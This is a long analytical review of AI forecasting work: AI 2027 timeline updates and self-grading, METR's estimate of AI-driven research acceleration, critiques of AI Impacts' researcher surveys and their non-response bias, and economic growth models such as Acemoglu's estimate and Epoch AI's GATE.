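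Its weakness is the data, because the doubling time comes largely from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift. The typical answer was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. METR's first developer trial had also shown how unreliable such estimates are. Kokotajlo accepts that the employees probably exaggerate, but argues that this would distort the growth rate only if they exaggerated more each time. He used 2 instead of 4 for the current level and lengthened the doubling time in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

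The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Customers' payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to an automated coder.

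All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all used the same model for the rest of the calculation. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

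The August dates were only slightly earlier than April's, and the authors remained very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, had a median of January 2029. The group also clarified that its dates assume AI advances as fast as technically possible, with no government intervention to slow it. Some forecasters had already assumed this but others may not have, so the clarification could explain part of any small change in the dates.

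In November Naam reported that the length of tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, while the group's uplift estimates come mostly from Anthropic. Anthropic hasn't released comparable figures, so it is hard to tell whether the companies differ or only measure differently.

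### Grading AI 2027

The group also checks its scenario against events. For each measurable prediction, it compares actual progress with the progress the scenario predicted by that date, then combines the results into an overall pace. In April 2026, this was about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, it was 70% to 90%, depending on which predictions the group counted and how it averaged them.

AI 2027 depicts coding as almost fully automated by early 2027, about 21 months after the scenario came out. At 75% of that speed, the same progress would take 28 months, until around August 2027, and at 60% it would take 35 months, until early 2028. Kokotajlo used the 75% figure in his August forecast, but it moved his automated coder date only a month earlier.

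The AI Futures Project thought that the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. It rated the next section lower, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes computing power. It also doubted that AI companies were as secure as the scenario predicted. Its largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen.

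The authors are grading their own predictions. Others can check the arithmetic in their published spreadsheet, but the authors decide what to count. Between April and August they dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, left out one about the largest Chinese company for lack of data, and split AI's effect on software research into two measures. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore doesn't by itself show that events were catching up with the scenario.

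Nobody can look up that effect on software research either. The authors compare a number they invented for the story with their own current estimate. They have since lowered their estimate of the effect at the time the story began, which makes reality look further behind. Their choices therefore don't always make the scenario look more accurate, but an independent grader could reasonably arrive at a different pace.

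Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, by a little. If both sets of grades are right, AI 2027 erred in the opposite direction from most forecasts, but by less than many of them.

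### The return to 2027

On 5 November 2026 METR published a report on Anthropic's progress, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. Judging by scores on well-specified tests, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They wouldn't have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

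Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That was five months ahead of AI 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

All of the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. This was a moderate change for Kokotajlo, who in August had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's forecast changed far more, since in August his median date for an automated coder, normally an earlier milestone, had been January 2030.

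The authors kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. They got a later date when they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2 in May. Simple extrapolations of other trends mostly gave dates in the second half of 2027, although one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The authors couldn't say with confidence why their model had been so wrong, so the few runs that matched are a weak basis for a new date.

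The forecast also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic were progressing only 1.3 times as fast as before, with AI still responsible for 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a factor of less than 1.25. Outsiders can't narrow the range themselves, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Critics could find mistakes in the April 2025 model by running its code, but no outsider can check the data behind this update.

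The update followed new evidence, and its authors credit no critic for it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but he also thought many of them should have updated their views months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their work was going.

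## AI Impacts and the criticisms of its surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts collects guesses from thousands of AI researchers, whereas the dates in AI 2027 came from a handful of forecasters. Its most widely quoted result is that half of the researchers see at least a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Critics have asked whether the researchers who answer really mean 5%, and whether they resemble those who don't reply. Some of the criticisms come from misunderstanding how the survey works, but the question about those who don't reply is the most important, and nobody has settled it.

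### Four rounds of the survey

Grace has run the survey four times. Each time, her team looks up people who have recently published in leading AI venues and writes to everyone whose email address it can find. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round added three conferences and a journal, and the team wrote to about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". The team sent many reminders and paid $50 for a completed survey, which takes about 15 minutes.

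The latest survey round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
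|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents analysed | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | above 15% | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar (general wording) | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

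The 2016 survey's question was instead about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as extinction, and the median answer, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was also 5%.

### Small counts and dropouts

To cover more topics, the survey gives each person only some of the questions, chosen at random. This explains why so few people seem to have answered about extinction. In 2022 only 149 of the 738 respondents answered the general question about it. In 2023 the team divided respondents among three wordings:

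| Cause of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of these versions. Respondents were randomly assigned a wording, so each group is a fair sample of the people who took the survey. In 2023, 2,704 people also answered a separate question about how good or bad the long-run effects of AI would be, and their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%.

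The small number of answers in 2022 made that year's estimates noisy, but the results changed little in 2023, when there were nearly nine times as many answers to the general wording. The mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed the same.

Another suspicion is that researchers who find the subject ridiculous quit the survey partway through. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace answers that 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the last page. She then assumes the worst case, in which the missing 5% were the least worried. Counting up from the least worried, the middle person of every 100 who started would then be the 45th of the 95 who remain, or roughly the 47th percentile of the recorded answers. If another 5% skipped the question and they too were the least worried, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile. The recorded answer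 at both points is still 5%, because so many people gave that number.

This is a complete answer to the complaint about dropouts.

### The 85% who never replied

The same method fails when applied to the people who ignored the invitation. If a share r of people reply, and everyone missing is less worried than everyone who replied, the true median is at this point in the recorded answers:

1 − 1/(2r)

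When r is 95%, this gives 47%. When r is 50%, it gives zero. When r is 15%, it gives a negative number, which means the median researcher is among those who didn't reply, and the recorded answers put no limit on what that person thinks. Suppose 40% of those who replied gave extinction at least a 10% chance, which is close to the 2023 results. With a 15% response rate, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6% to 91%.

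Nonresponse probably biased the results to some degree, and the dispute is over how much. Grace posted a summary of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter objected to the 15% response rate. The commenter noted that some leading medical journals want at least 60% or 65%, and suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open the survey. Grace's team had cited an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and suggested that about 10% was normal for very large mailings. The commenter was rightly not reassured, since other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

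The most useful reply came from Paul Christiano, whom a copy of the discussion identifies by name. He helped found AI Impacts, so he is not a neutral judge, but he asked the critic to say how big the effect might be. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are worried and 750 are not. If 20% of the worried ones reply and 10% of the others do, the survey gets 50 worried replies and 75 unworried ones. It then reports that 40% of researchers are worried, when the truth is 25%. In general, if a share o of the replies are worried and worried people reply s times as often as others, the true share is

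o / (o + s(1 − o)).

| How often worried researchers reply, compared with others | True share, if 40% of replies are worried |
|---|---|
| Two thirds as often | 50% |
| Equally often | 40% |
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| Twice | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |
| 6 times | 10% |

Christiano said he would be surprised if the results were off by even a factor of two, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The team had found that groups, such as academics and people in industry, differed by at most about 1.5 times. He therefore guessed that a reported 40% might really be anywhere from 30% to 50%. The critic offered no competing number but cited a computer science professor, sympathetic to worries about AI, whose colleagues seemed much less concerned than the survey suggested.

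The broad result holds within the range Christiano found believable, since worried researchers would have to reply six times as often as others to turn a true 10% into a reported 40%. The 5% median is more sensitive to differences in response rates. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance. If they were only 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, which is within Christiano's range, the true median would be below 5%.

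A few people who didn't take the survey have explained why. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Refusals for that reason would bias the results. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer requests for work from strangers. She guessed that the survey attracts junior researchers, who get less email. That could also affect the results, though the direction isn't obvious.

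Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace suggested that people like Dietterich might make up about 10% of non-respondents, though she thought this was probably too high. She argues that even 10% would have little effect. That group would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they all thought the risk negligible and everyone else resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers, which is still 5%. Her arithmetic is correct, but she assumes that the other 90% of non-respondents hold typical views, which the critics dispute.

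### Indirect evidence about who replies

AI Impacts has tried several ways to address the problem. Each makes some kinds of bias less likely, but none measures the opinions of the people who never reply.

Because the invitation didn't mention risk, most people probably decided whether to reply without knowing that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything. Even if all of them were less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median for people who opened it would be at about the 41st percentile of the answers, which is just under 5% on the question about extremely bad outcomes. So people who looked and left can't have distorted the results much. But people may still have recognised the survey, which has been in the news since 2017, or its organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including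 those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and response rates hardly varied, though she cautions that this wasn't a careful experiment.

In 2023 the team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women were about 10% of those invited but nearer 7% of respondents, because they replied at roughly two thirds of the average rate. That gap can't move any overall percentage by more than three or four points. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied somewhat less often than average, and those who did reply tended to see more risk, so their underrepresentation would make the survey understate concern. These comparisons make large distortions from gender or education unlikely, but they don't show whether people who replied held different opinions from people with the same background who didn't.

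Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. Respondents were asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar was 5%, the same as for everyone. People who take the survey because they care about AI risk would hardly give those answers, so they can't be responsible for that median. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. However, this evidence is more convincing against a bias from enthusiasts replying than against one from sceptics not replying, because a researcher who finds the topic silly has probably thought little about it too and may be especially unlikely to reply.

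For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people who chose to attend a Harvard event about these risks. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The wording, population and year all differed, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap, but AI Impacts' respondents evidently don't answer like people who were drawn by the topic.

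### The same question in different words

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close or the date for occupations should be earlier.

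Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before people answered about all occupations, they had to consider four, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name one that they thought would be automated late. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some people may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the survey told them to consider only whether this would be feasible.

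A smaller change also had a large effect. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take for all tasks to reach them. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. The 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. AI Impacts gives the two formats equal weight, without knowing which is more accurate.

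AI Impacts has always reported these effects, so critics who mention them are mostly repeating its own caveat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an outside review from April 2026, also lists them among the limits of expert surveys, and adds that AI researchers may be unusually optimistic about their own field. But the review misdescribes the question about tasks as asking when machines could do most professions as well as a typical human. The question actually asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply, which is a much higher bar, so the review makes the gap look less strange than it is.

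Question wording affects the forecast dates far more than it affects the direction they have moved. In 2023, even the question format that produced the later date gave an earlier one than the combined forecast of 2022. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers have come to expect faster progress than it is for any particular year.

The answers about extinction are also inconsistent, though less so. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% for the question about loss of control and 5% for the general question. Grace argues that if people give at least 5% to a narrow version of the risk, they must give at least 5% to the broad one. The same reasoning would put the broad risk at 10% or more, above the 5% median from asking about it directly.

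Dietterich also objected that some questions require respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. He is right about the question on extremely bad outcomes, but the three wordings of the extinction question don't include that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took the survey and regretted it, complained that it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, because the questions also cover severe and permanent disempowerment, and comments from some respondents suggest that they had other disasters in mind. Headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate the researchers' answers.

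### Whether people who say 5% mean 5%

Few people have practice with small probabilities, and someone who thinks a disaster is extremely unlikely might write "5%" because it is a small number. One reader of Grace's summary took the 5% answer to mean "small chance, don't know" and treated it as an upper limit on what researchers really believe.

The strongest evidence for this comes from a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered with a percentage. Reducing 5% by that much would give about 1 in 20 million.

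Grace replies that a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and wants a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant a tiny chance. She adds that, as far as she knows, only one study has found such an extreme effect, and that nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are better.

These are good reasons to doubt that people were just rounding up. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that many people have no settled estimate and that the format supplies one. Grace notes that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, so reflection doesn't seem to lower them. But people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it, so this comparison can't show how reflection would change everyone else's estimates. AI Impacts already assigns other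 wordings at random, and it could settle much of this by giving some respondents the "1 in X" format in a future round.

### What the 2024 round added

The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5% to 10% in the 2024 round, mostly because people choose round numbers. When many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%, the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half of respondents answer at least 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% did so, depending on the question's wording, and in 2024 the figure for all three wordings combined was 51%. The mean across the three wordings rose much less, from about 16.6% to 18.2%.

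The response rate also fell by a third between the two rounds. Christiano had argued that a biased sample can still show how opinion changes, but that works only if the bias stays about the same. The drop makes small changes in opinion harder to interpret, though it doesn't prove that different kinds of people replied. The 2024 survey had 1,198 fewer respondents than AI Impacts' own 2023 round, so AI Impacts can't be right to call it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

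Removing the 472 respondents who had been invited by mistake cut the replies by 23%. Grace had criticised a rival survey, by O'Donovan and colleagues, partly because it had apparently excluded 20% of its completed responses. Excluding people outside the survey's population is sensible, but some people who never replied must also have been invited by mistake, so the 10% response rate is only approximate.

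Portfolio reports a new caveat about the population surveyed. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to in the venues the survey draws on, so their researchers, who see the newest systems first, are probably underrepresented. The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published, and Grace had promised them "soon" almost a year earlier.

Opinion on other questions was divided or had hardly changed. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. The share wanting progress to be *much* slower rose from 5% to 9%. Some 72% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, compared with 70% in 2023. More respondents were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%). Portfolio also mentions a survey of more than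 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with AI Impacts' results, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

### Changes and rebuttals

The survey's expansion from two venues to six is the clearest case of critics changing it. Grace and her colleagues told Scientific American that they had worked to answer criticism of earlier rounds, especially the complaint that too few people had responded to represent the field. The expansion nearly quadrupled the number of respondents. The critics had asked for a reasonable check, but Grace and her colleagues found that people from the new venues held much the same opinions as people from the old ones. Mitchell still objects that the list leaves out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, and the 2024 round used the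 same six venues.

The reasons for the other changes are less clear. The 2023 comparison with non-respondents addressed an obvious objection, but AI Impacts does not credit any critic for it. The payments were part of its own attempts to get more replies. In the 2024 round, it also gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people invited did so, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research. Another common reason was lack of time, which is hard to interpret because a more worried person might have found the time.

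Readers of Grace's summary had asked for ranges instead of single years, and for a test of how much the results depended on the statistical method. AI Impacts then published a reanalysis in December 2024 and released its code. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and saying that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. One reader had proposed almost exactly this in January, though that may be a coincidence, since the weaknesses were easy to see. News reports on the 2024 round still gave a single year for each question.

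The 2023 paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Grace cites journal publication as a reply to people who call the work low quality. The same journal had published the 2016 round, so this wasn't a new standard for the survey. The critic of the response rate had complained that it didn't appear until around page 20. The preprint's abstract didn't mention bias in who took part. In the journal's abstract, the team says that it took steps to reduce this bias and that most groups replied at similar rates, but it still doesn't give the response rate. The team also corrected an error in the preprint, where it had written that all but four of 39 tasks would probably be feasible within ten years and then listed six exceptions. It doesn't say whether critics, reviewers or its own checks led to either change.

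The AI Impacts FAQ itself changed no numbers. Grace mainly uses it to rebut criticisms, but she blames some of the misunderstandings on her team's brief description of its methods in 2022. She also accepts that expert predictions are unreliable and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate.

She says it would help to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether their answers differ. The critic on the forum had suggested a similar experiment in January 2024, with $100 payments to a random sample of about 4,000 researchers, and Christiano had agreed that it could measure the bias well. Grace replied then that her team had already tried $100 and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. A much larger payment might work better. If it raised the response rate above half, even the worst-case calculation would begin to put a limit on the true median.

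## Economic models and the objection that bottlenecks slow growth

The forecasts described so far mostly concern when AI will be able to do people's work. Some forecasters also expect the economy to grow many times faster once it can. Many economists object that forecasts based on computing power leave out the bottlenecks that would remain. They argue that some tasks will stay hard to automate, that companies need years to build factories and data centres, and that people need years to change how they work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put most weight on this slow adoption, or diffusion. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

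### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize later that year, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. He relied on Hulten's theorem. If AI simply makes individual tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly

share of tasks affected × average saving on those tasks.

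Writing in *Fortune* (2024), Acemoglu put the share at 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years and the average saving at about 14%. Before rounding, these multiply to 0.66% over the whole decade. His first draft gave 0.71%, in the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted. He argued that even this could be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn. Many later tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. GDP would rise somewhat more than productivity, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

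Other economists have published higher estimates. An investment firm's compilation, Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), lists estimates of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with 0.07 for Acemoglu. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* notes that Goldman Sachs predicted AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. All of these estimates are far below explosive growth, which forecasters usually define as more than 30% a year.

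Acemoglu's result is small because his inputs are small. If AI affected 40% of tasks and saved half their cost, the same formula would give 20%. His 14% cost saving comes from studies of the generative AI tools available by early 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. The estimate is reasonable for those tools but weak evidence about an AI that could do most jobs. Hulten's theorem also becomes inaccurate when the changes are large, because the result then varies with how much the tasks depend on each other.

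### When AI does half the work

Suppose an economy depends equally on two groups of tasks. AI does one group and people do the other. If x is the amount of AI work and the amount of human work stays at 1, one possible formula for output is

Y = (0.5/x + 0.5)^(−1).

When x is 1, output is 1. Ten times as much AI work raises output to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of AI work raises it above 2, because the human half of the work becomes the bottleneck. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

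### How GATE works

Epoch AI built this kind of bottleneck into its model of AI and the world economy, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, and research into better hardware and software. The planner tries to give people as much consumption as possible over time, counting future consumption for less.
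2. This investment increases the world's effective computing power. Better hardware designs improve only newly built machines, while better software makes every machine more useful. Building very quickly costs extra.
3. The model ranks all tasks from easiest to hardest. As developers train AI with more computing power, the share of tasks it can do rises, until it can do everything.
4. The computing power not used for training runs "digital workers", who do the same work as people on any task AI can handle. Together with people and capital, they produce output.
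5. The planner invests part of the larger output, and the loop starts again.

The formula for output is

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ, where T = (∫₀¹ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ).

Tᵢ is the work that people and digital workers do on task i, and T combines the work on all tasks. K is ordinary capital, F is land and other resources in fixed supply, and A is a fixed level of technology. By default, α is 0.35 and μ is zero, so land does not limit growth.

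The strength of the bottleneck depends on ρ. Any value below zero makes tasks complements, meaning that more work on one task is worth less without more work on the others. A value of −1 gives the formula in the example above, and more negative values make the bottleneck tighter. Epoch AI chose −0.65 by averaging the two ends of a published range of estimates for the economy as a whole. (The exact average is −0.69, but the difference hardly matters.)

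If AI does a share f of tasks in unlimited amounts and nobody changes jobs, T can grow at most by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ):

| ρ | AI does 30% of tasks | AI does 50% | AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (loosest bottleneck GATE allows) | 5.9 | 32 | 100,000 |
| −0.65 (default) | 1.7 | 2.9 | 35 |
| −1 (the example above) | 1.4 | 2 | 10 |
| −5 (tightest bottleneck GATE allows) | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.6 |

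If workers move from the tasks AI takes over to the remaining ones, each of these limits rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − f), so the limit in the example goes from 2 to 4. GATE assumes by default that workers move instantly and at no cost.

If the share of tasks that are automated stays fixed, growth must eventually fade. Explosive growth happens when that share rises quickly. With ρ at −1, going from 50% of tasks automated to 90% raises the limit on output from 2 to 10. If that took five years and capital kept up, the economy could grow by about 38% a year. If it took 50 years, growth would be about 3.3% a year. Economists and forecasters could therefore agree on ρ, which measures how easily tasks substitute for one another, and still disagree widely about growth because they expect automation to proceed at different speeds.

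### Which settings produce explosive growth

With its default settings, GATE predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised that growth could exceed 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth required AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth typically still accelerated a lot with much tighter bottlenecks.

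Potlogea and Ho thought the 23% figure was extremely unlikely to be right. While developing the model, Epoch AI had looked for missing forces that might slow growth and added three optional extensions. In one, AI developers undervalue their research because others get some of the benefit. In another, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and in the third, people can't change tasks. With all three on, the modeled economy still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their 20th-century peak. Growth became explosive around full automation.

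The extensions still assume that AI eventually becomes able to do every task, and the model has no setting in which people keep some tasks permanently. Investors in the model may doubt that AI will get that far, but they always turn out to be wrong. Users can delay full automation by raising the computing power it requires, slow construction by making rapid investment more expensive, and limit long-run growth by giving land a share of output.

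If people always had to do a tenth of all tasks, the result might not change much. The default value of ρ would still allow a 35-fold increase, enough for about 13 years of growth at 30% a year. Unless tasks depend on each other far more than Epoch AI assumes, slow adoption and slow investment are stronger objections than a few tasks that AI can't do.

GATE is least convincing on adoption and investment. Its planner can assign digital workers to a task as soon as AI can do it. The planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain the gap, and took it as some evidence that real investors were spending too little. They acknowledged that GATE might instead be wrong in ways investors can see. An error in the model seems more likely, given how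 implausible they found its growth forecast.

### What reviewers thought of GATE

Epoch AI asked for reviews before it published the model. Ben Golub, an economist, called it an impressive achievement and thought a good economics journal might publish it. His main criticism was that the model keeps ρ fixed. An AI that does routine work for an expert today might replace or supervise that expert later, so people and AI could become more or less complementary over time. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed. He also wanted a fuller discussion of new kinds of work, and pointed out that a model with a single planner can't show how taxes, subsidies or competition between companies would affect investment.

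The published paper lists the fixed ρ among its limitations and refers readers to the research Golub recommended, so his review probably prompted or strengthened that caveat. The formula stayed the same.

Two other economists, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, discussed the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell said that Epoch AI had given little justification for the curve that converts computing power into automated tasks, even though the whole model depends on it. He also objected to using one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, because nobody knows how to measure the relationship between trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin added that using a single value is common practice in macroeconomics. Benzell had commented on an earlier version and said that Epoch AI had only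 partly dealt with his feedback.

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who had influenced Kokotajlo's dates, made the opposite complaint. He thought GATE effectively ignored AI that is faster or better than people, and its most aggressive preset was much slower than his own median forecast. Potlogea and Ho took the criticism from both sides as a reason to trust the model somewhat more. But Greenblatt and the economists were criticising different parts of the model, so both could be right.

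Epoch AI acknowledges that its model leaves out many factors. Some could slow growth, such as shortages of training data, market power and the need for robots to do physical work. Another, AI's effect on technology outside computing, could speed growth up. When it launched the model, Epoch AI warned people not to treat the results as precise predictions and promised further analysis. Three months later the default forecast for 2027 was still 23%, so Epoch AI had answered its critics mainly with caveats and optional settings.

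GATE grew mostly from Epoch AI's own research. In the launch announcement, Epoch described the model as a synthesis of many years of work on algorithms, computing power and returns to research. Epoch also wanted to bring economists and AI researchers together, and it built economists' main objection into the production function. It developed the three extensions before the public reviews, in response to its own doubts about the results.

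### Broad automation instead of automated research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* accepts more of the economists' case. It disputes the idea that AI will transform the economy mainly by speeding up science. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.4 percentage points (roughly 20%) of that growth. Investment in equipment and buildings contributed about half of it. The United States also spends around 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D, so replacing ordinary labour would be worth more.

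Epoch AI argues that even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, a 1% increase in R&D spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour. This is its answer to the objection that spending understates the value of R&D because many people benefit without paying for it.

The essay also casts doubt on a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers repeatedly improve their own software and run more copies of themselves on a fixed stock of computers. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this was about as likely as not if research effort was all that mattered. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7. Epoch AI calculated that if the same figure applied to research effort and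 experiments, the acceleration would end before software became ten times more efficient. In GATE's formula, 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43. If experiments accounted for half the work, unlimited research effort would then raise research output at most fivefold. Epoch AI says nobody has a good estimate of the real figure for AI research.

The essay's last argument is that research requires more than reasoning. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. It concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over R&D. Epoch AI still thought broad automation might make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as today, though its staff disagree about some of these questions.

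### Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the feedback loop that the essay doubted. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his eight co-authors work at universities. They asked whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their simplest usable form, the condition is

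r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, e is how strongly research effort responds to better AI, and c is how strongly AI's capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another.

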